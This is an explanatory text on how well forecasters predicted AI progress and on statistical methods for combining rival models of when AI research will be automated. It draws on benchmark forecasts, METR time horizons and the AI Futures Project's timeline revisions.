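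| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models contributed to all four. In the extreme case where the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts', which favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress, but a single mistake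 may explain all four of their low forecasts.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Results on tests such as MATH were far into the upper tail of what experts and superforecasters had predicted. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated, and the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Both contests included MATH, so their findings are only partly independent.

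Across all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those questions. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have done badly.

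### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey whose respondents, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, include leading AI scientists, economists and staff at AI companies. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

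A commenter on that post points out that the test had only 15 problems. The 14% forecast therefore meant about two problems solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 15 runs from 15% to 58%. The forecast still missed, because the question was about the best score, and luck counts towards that. When many models attempt a small test, the best score tends to overstate the ability of the model that achieved it, and forecasters should allow for this.

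A single median that turns out too low is also weak evidence of miscalibration, since a calibrated forecaster's medians are too low half the time. The probability the experts gave to a score of 33% or more is a better test.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. The four-month doubling time usually quoted then would have led to more than six hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. All three medians will probably be too low, but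 METR has since introduced a new task suite, so the result may depend on which suite counts.

### A survey of 2025, and AI 2027

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025 appear below.

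| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
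| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

People who already expected fast progress forecast benchmark results much more accurately than the 2022 superforecasters had, but over a much shorter period. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but even from the correct $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the bolder respondents expected would have given only $19.2 billion.

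*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems automating programming and then surpassing people at everything by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The mean of all 15 numerical predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, they preferred to average by category so that it would not dominate. This is a sensible way to handle correlated questions, but it makes the headline figure depend on how they drew the categories.

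Accuracy varied widely across the components. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as predicted, depending on which version of the forecast is used, because the graph originally published contained a mistake. Scoring a forecast reliably requires that it be clear which number is the forecast.

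Such a grade measures pace rather than calibration, because a scenario gives one path and no probabilities. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Events should come later than a calibrated forecaster's median about half the time.

Early grades can also change quickly. In a later comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that the low grade for AI's help with research was mostly due to a lower estimate of its starting level. In the scenario, AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's November assessment of Anthropic implies a factor of 1.67 from AI's added help since late 2025. The two figures use different baselines, but the prediction looks much better than it did in February.

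### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people make forecasts, which it combines into a community prediction. In 2023, Metaculus analysed its record on AI using 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or date. It scored the number and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores of all the implied questions "will the answer be at most x?"

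| | Brier, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction (weighted and extremised) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus community beat both a forecaster who always says 50% and one who treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely, but the first is easy to beat. If only 30% of the yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes", answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about the same as the community's 0.207. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated community on the same questions, and the simulated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out moderate overconfidence.

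Published scores omit overdue questions that remain unresolved. According to *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, someone who had written many of the AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones, but had not done so 18 months later. If the omitted questions differ from the resolved ones, the scores are biased in an unknown direction.

### Which way the errors ran

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The clearest exception is SWE-bench Verified, where scores fell short of forecasts, perhaps partly because some of the problems were faulty. A model that solved none of the problems OpenAI's audit found faulty could score at most 84%, below the forecasts of 85% in *AI 2027* and 88% in the survey. Epoch AI doubted that faults had capped the scores, noting that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

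Forecasters also underestimated revenue, even when they were optimistic about the technology. Ajeya Cotra, who ranked third among the survey's 421 forecasters, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

Forecasters often overestimated other effects of AI. The survey's respondents expected about three times as much public concern as there was. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion about four months earlier than it did. Experts and forecasters also overestimated how many novices with language models would succeed in the biology trial. Forecasters have overestimated progress outside AI too. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was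 0.01 million.

One apparent underestimate of risk is ambiguous. The survey's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "High", which it did. Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated how much language models would help people without expertise. But OpenAI first gave that rating as a precaution, so respondents may have misjudged the company's policy rather than its models. The median forecasts that the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings would rise were 60% and 65%, and both ratings did rise. Together, the three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three related decisions by one company are too few to show that the respondents lacked skill.

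Raising every forecast of AI progress would therefore be a poor correction. It would have improved the forecasts of benchmarks and revenue but worsened those of public concern and laboratory skill.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. Metaculus (2026) compared a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on unresolved questions. Negative scores mean the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 (95% confidence interval −28.6 to −11.4) and −1.25 in spring 2026 (−4.9 to 2.4). The improvement is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck if the two sets of questions were comparable. But the spring result does not show that the teams are equal, just as the biology trial did not show that language models have no effect. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

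AI systems did better later in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that they came first, second and fifth in a Metaculus contest that ended in September. It also says that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested AI had reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company explains that "parity" here means "statistically indistinguishable", and compares the contests to exhibition matches.

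AI models had earlier seemed to match superforecasters, but this did not last. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on a preliminary ForecastBench table in March, but only one did by April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but such reversals are to be expected with small samples. At that time, superforecasters scored 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, and the best AI scored 0.059.

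In December 2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reported a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. The scores of 0.227 and 0.059 come from different questions with different base-rate uncertainty, so the gap between them does not mean that AI forecasters improved fourfold. Some claims that AI matches superforecasters are based on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, argues against trusting these claims because answers can leak in through search results or training data.

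By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged AI forecasters equal to or better than the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Policymakers often need answers to such questions, and specialists still think AI systems trail superforecasters on them.

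### Pooling and extremising

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the average of several forecasts never scores worse than the mean of the individual scores, though it can do worse than the best individual. For example, if two people give 60% and 90% to an event that happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Pooling did not correct the superforecasters' pessimism about AI, because they shared it.

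Adding weaker forecasters can also make a pool worse. When Metaculus tried teams of different sizes, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Performance declined as teams grew beyond ten.

Extremising pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each learns a different, independent fact that raises their estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds and reach 93%, but the median of the three forecasts is only 70%. If all three had learned the same fact, 70% would be right and extremising would make the group overconfident.

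Metaculus's weighted and extremised prediction beat the community prediction on yes-or-no AI questions but did worse on numerical ones. One of the analysts explained in the comments that the community was already overconfident on some of the worst numerical questions, and extremising made the overconfidence worse. Across all subjects, the score improved only slightly, from 0.127 to 0.122, according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. The method also gives more weight to people with better records, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of extremising.

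A forecaster with a record can estimate the right adjustment instead of assuming it:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

A value of b above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards 50%. For the invented forecaster with 100 questions, a = −0.29 and b = 0.5 turn a 10% forecast into 20% and an 80% forecast into 60%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that fitting this adjustment to bots improved their average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

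### Base rates, ranges and recorded updates

A reference class is a group of similar past cases whose outcomes supply a starting probability, or base rate. Among prize-winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. These figures come from a survey of bot makers that compared many features, so some differences will be due to chance. The strong performance of the mechanical rules in the 2022 tournament is better evidence that base rates help. Forecasters still have to choose the reference class, and for an AI benchmark, recent benchmarks are a better choice than the general assumption that most things change slowly.

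When forecasters state a range in advance, others can count how often their ranges contain the answer. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended ForecastBench's trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It reported parity in July 2026, within that interval. This is only one success, and the interval spans two years, but the forecast was still informative. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* notes that the forecaster Nate Silver had expected parity to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one to two. In February, Metaculus (2026) gave only dates, projecting that AI would pass its community by April and its professionals by mid-2027. In May, *AI forecasting in 2026* still described bots as nearing the community. Without a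 range, it is hard to judge whether a miss of a month or two matters.

A record of past updates shows whether forecasters revise their estimates sensibly. Someone who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now, so a long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. It would take further rises to establish a pattern. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, publishes its revisions in dated posts, and its forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025.

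Some evidence suggests that feedback improves calibration. The machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's contest were better calibrated in the second year, after they had seen the first year's results. The superforecasters in the contest could also learn from those results, but they continued to underestimate progress.

### From short-run accuracy to long-run forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, accurate short-run forecasters did not agree about the distant future, so they had no shared view for others to adopt. Correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

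Noise may be part of the reason. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1, which is too small to detect reliably with 169 participants. The long-run disagreement may also concern something the short-run questions don't test. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year but disagree about whether high scores lead to machines that replace workers.

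Evidence about how well forecasting skill holds up over longer periods also comes only from short ones. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This supports trusting superforecasters over a year, but it is little evidence of how accurate they would be over the next 75 years.

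More questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, but they will probably provide little evidence about whether superforecasters or domain experts forecast better. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If a reader starts out trusting both groups equally, a "yes" would raise the probability that the experts had the better view from 50% to 90%. A "no", which both groups considered far more likely, would lower it only to 48%.

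## Combining rival models of when AI research will be automated

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, because it hasn't happened. Forecasters have to extend present trends, and they disagree about which trends matter and what curves those trends will follow. A forecaster can combine several models instead of choosing one, but must then justify both the weights and the method of combining them.

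### One gap and three growth rates

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon would take log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. In January 2026, METR gave three doubling times, which differ in when the fitted trend starts.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Weight |
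|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 50% |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 30% |
| 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | 20% |

The weights are invented and would suit someone who trusts recent data most. They give a mean of 15 months. Suppose each trend, if correct, predicts the date with a standard deviation of two months. The combined forecast, or mixture, then gives only a 13% chance that the date falls within a month of the mean. It gives a 34% chance of less than a year and a 21% chance of more than 20 months. A developer that needs safeguards in place by the date should consider the 34% chance of having less than a year, which the mean doesn't show.

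The spread is also less sensitive to the weights than the mean is. Swapping the 50% and 20% weights raises the mean from 15 months to 19, but only moves the 95% range from 8–27 months to 9–28. Almost seven-eighths of the variance comes from disagreement between the trends, so estimating each trend more precisely would hardly narrow the forecast. Starting from 8 hours, which seemed easier to defend for Opus 4.6, would add two to four months.

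### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging sets the weights by applying Bayes' rule to whole models. For a model M and data D,

p(M | D) ∝ p(M) × p(D | M),

and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The prior p(M) is how credible the model was before the data. The second factor, p(D | M), is the probability the model gave to the data, averaged over all the values its parameters might have had:

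p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

This average penalises flexible models. A model that could have fitted almost any data spreads its probability across many possible datasets, so it assigns less to the one observed.

GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, and Faisal's report on METR's new task suite suggests a horizon of around 40 hours, or one work week. The three trends predicted 62, 36 and 25 hours. If measured horizons typically differ from the correct trend's prediction by a factor of 1.6, the new result changes the weights on the three trends from 50%, 30% and 20% to 44%, 39% and 17%. The middle trend came closest, but one noisy measurement is weak evidence and the change of suite makes it weaker, so the weights still depend mostly on the forecaster's prior.

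The weights also depend on details that hardly affect the predictions. If an analyst doubles the width of a vague prior on one parameter, p(D | M) roughly halves, even though the fitted curve barely changes.

### When every model is false

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is true, which assumes that one of the models is true. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. One model predicts a success rate of 50% and the other predicts 80%. Both are wrong, but the data are about 4,700 times as probable under the first. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian model averaging gives the first model 99.98% of the weight and predicts a success rate of 50%. More data would further increase the weight on the first model, even though it is wrong.

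Stacking chooses the weights that would have predicted best. It leaves out each observation yᵢ in turn, fits every model to the remaining data D₋ᵢ, and picks the weights w that maximise

Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | D₋ᵢ, Mₖ).

In the example, stacking gives two-thirds of the weight to the 50% model and one-third to the 80% model, which together predict exactly 60%. The weights describe a useful blend of two false models, not the probability that either model is true.

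Stacking can't correct an error that all the models share. If the two models had estimated the success rate at 70% and 80%, the best blend would put all the weight on the first and still be too high. Stacking also needs known outcomes to set the weights. Forecasters of research automation can weight models only by how well they predict the next few months of benchmark scores, and a model that does this well may be poor at predicting three years ahead.

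A forecaster can also reserve some probability for models that nobody has thought of. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Halstead's model gave a 70% chance that AI will have automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Giving 20% of the weight to an unknown model with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035 would produce the same figures.

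### Linear and logarithmic pools

Both methods above use a linear pool, which is a weighted average of probabilities. A logarithmic pool multiplies them instead, each raised to the power of its weight:

linear: p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

logarithmic: p ∝ Π pᵢ^wᵢ.

Linear and logarithmic pools can give very different forecasts of a date. With equal weights on only the fastest and slowest METR trends, the linear pool has two peaks, at 11 and 24 months, while the logarithmic pool has a single peak at about 18 months. The logarithmic pool has the same two-month standard deviation as each trend alone, and nearly all its probability falls on dates that are very unlikely under both trends.

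A linear pool suits a forecaster who thinks one of the trends is right but doesn't know which. A logarithmic pool makes more sense if the truth probably lies between them, for example because growth will slow from the fast rate towards the slow one. Because a logarithmic pool multiplies the models' probabilities, it also rules out any outcome to which even one model gives a probability of zero.

### Curves that fit the past equally well

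The three METR trends all assume steady doubling. In February 2026 Moss fitted four curves to METR's data: one that doubles steadily, two that speed up, and one that levels off. Their cross-validated log scores were within about six points of each other, and their Brier scores were all about 0.067. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon. If a mixture gives that curve any weight, it includes some chance that the horizon never reaches one month, so the mean date is infinite. The median may still be finite, which is another reason to look at the whole distribution.

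Moss also estimated when AI would reach an 80% horizon of 125 years, one possible threshold for automating coding. An even mix of the two accelerating curves gave a mean date of about April 2031, and steady doubling gave one about 1.7 years later. Switching between two definitions of "80% success" whose horizons differ roughly tenfold had a smaller effect, changing the date by less than a year. One reader objected that the accelerating curves would fit the slower progress before 2024 badly. Moss then added the older data and found that the models' scores were, if anything, closer together.

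Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, on four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, though several accelerating curves also did well. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, so recent training may have helped less there. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

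Epoch ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Suppose two curves differ by one point on Epoch's capabilities index after six months, and the gap grows with the square of time. After three years they would differ by 36 points, more than two years of progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. A six-month test that could barely separate the two curves would therefore be weak evidence about which is more accurate over three years.

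Curves that fit the data equally well can have different causes, and arguments about those causes can sometimes help us choose between the curves. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January results, attributes much of the fast growth since 2024 to companies spending a rising share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error. Once that share is large, it can't keep rising so quickly, so the post predicted a return in 2026 or 2027 to the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

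As Lewis argues, the curve's shape also depends on the measure used, so evidence that it is "hyperbolic" applies to one index rather than to AI capability itself.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a model in December 2025 that is meant to represent causes as well as trends. In the model, computing power and research labour produce better training methods. Better methods and more computing power both raise "effective compute", the amount of computing that would be needed to reach the same ability with fixed methods. As effective compute rises, AI becomes more capable and does more of the coding, and later supplies more of the "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. This speeds up research, which raises effective compute again.

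The model's forecasts concern three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI for which the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher would make the company prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

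The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, originally based on METR's time horizon. This method requires choosing a horizon that would be enough, and the forecasters admit that perhaps no finite horizon would be. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected horizons to stop being very meaningful once AI could do month-long tasks 80% of the time, well short of the horizons the model used.

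The forecasters had already had trouble with an earlier model, built for *AI 2027*. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, infinitely many doublings take d/(1 − 0.9), or 10d, months. With d at 4.5, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is less than four years.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this curve for reaching infinity at nearly the same time wherever it started, and for fitting past data badly. To illustrate the first point, suppose the target is ten doublings away and d is 4.5 months. A starting horizon 64 times shorter would delay reaching the target by 27 months under steady doubling, but by only about seven months on this curve. The conclusion therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the measured horizon.

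The forecasters accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended a curve that reaches infinity. They argued that an AI able to do every task people can do, however long, has an infinite horizon at a finite level of ability. This is a good argument that the curve must steepen at some point, but it doesn't show that the steepening had begun by 2025 or that 10% per doubling was the right amount.

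### April 2026: faster trends and a lower bar

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he was impressed by Opus 4.6.

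A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered to Kokotajlo's date. It assumes that the 80% horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a steady rate, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years would take 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the 50 months to 44. The faster trend therefore saves 19 months and the lower requirement another six. The full model also includes feedback from AI research, so the actual changes were different.

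Even the 19 months are not purely the result of new evidence, since METR's estimate of the doubling time had fallen largely because its new suite used different tasks. The lower estimate is a correction if the old suite was misleading, but if the new one just has a different mix of easy and hard tasks, part of the revision reflects the choice of tasks.

### August 2026: three methods that agreed

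In August the forecasters added two alternatives to the time horizon. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The model runs each method separately and combines the results in a linear pool.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version of the uplift method. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, an Automated Coder needs U, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

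t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, d = 5 months and U = 20.

| Assumptions | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months |

The 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, after a correction for the unusually strong Claude Mythos. The 32 is the median requirement in the full model. The 1.04 is the smaller speed-up in METR's second programming trial, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

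Kokotajlo argues that staff may exaggerate their uplift, but that this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration were growing. That holds if they always overstate u − 1 by the same factor, because the error cancels. But if they overstate u itself by a constant factor of 1.2, true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and u − 1 doubled almost six times instead of 3.6. Uplift would then be lower today than reported, but growing faster.

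All three methods gave Kokotajlo "basically the same answer, independently", which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But one person guessed the parameters for all three, and the methods share the model's assumptions about computing power and research. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before setting the parameters. Lifland did look at the results first for the simple uplift model.

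Correlated estimates, like correlated forecasting questions, provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If each of the three estimates has a standard deviation of 12 months, averaging them would reduce it to 6.9 months with independent estimates, but only to 10.7 months with a correlation of 0.7 between every pair. METR's three doubling times are also correlated, because the trend since 2019 includes all the data used for the trend since 2024.

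As a fourth check, Kokotajlo compared the pace of events with *AI 2027*. The forecasters had raised their estimate of that pace from about 65% of the scenario's to roughly 75%, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. But they had also removed old predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, which had been far too optimistic. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change in which predictions were compared.

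Other changes made the new forecasts hard to compare with the old ones. The model now allowed for the time needed to train a new AI before a better method can help, which slowed progress in its later stages. The forecasters also specified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of them had assumed this while the documentation implied otherwise. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent automation by a certain date, a 50% chance of automation by then under the new definition means a 40% chance that it will actually happen, with no change in the evidence.

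### November 2026: a result the model considered unlikely

The next revision was much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November.

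All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They used several methods to arrive at the new dates.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
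|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The first row comes from simulating many futures with different settings for the uncertain parameters, and discarding those that don't show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. This correctly applies Bayes' rule if the model's structure is right. But if fewer than 4% of runs meet that condition, 10,000 simulations leave fewer than 400, all from the edge of the model's range. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the date later, because growth between May and November is then slower than in most of the runs kept by the November condition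 alone.

The surprise is also evidence against the model. If a rival model gave the same result a 20% chance, the odds should shift towards the rival by a factor of at least five. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to their model's parameters and structure to explain the error, but reached no strong conclusion. Until they know what went wrong, the February date deserves less trust than the few surviving runs suggest.

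The size of the surprise depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's factor would be only 1.23. That would not have surprised the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not settle how much of the acceleration is due to AI, but if that share is small, the case for revising the model so sharply is weaker.

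The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because the methods draw heavily on data from the same company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's test scores turn out to be misleading, many of these forecasts will change together. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is not independent either, since it extends METR's estimate, and Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on a draft. It finds that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

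In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting for not having believed what the companies told them. He also argues that a good plan must work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

### A simpler model and much later dates

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher's model of when AI will have almost fully automated AI research as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Comparing the two models helps show whether a forecast depends on the details that were removed. If their forecasts agree, those details probably matter little, but both models could still be wrong about a feature they share, such as how better AI feeds back into research.

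Expert panels rely less on a single model, and their dates are decades later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The experts' two figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so they would expect it to become more likely than not only after that date.

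Some of the gap exists because the forecasts answer different questions. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. The panel's forecasts also include the possibility that governments or companies slow AI down, which the AI Futures Project leaves out. These differences don't seem enough to explain a gap of two decades, and the panel answered before METR's November report.

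Recent forecasting accuracy favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. But in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their beliefs about the distant future, so it is a weak reason to ignore the panel.

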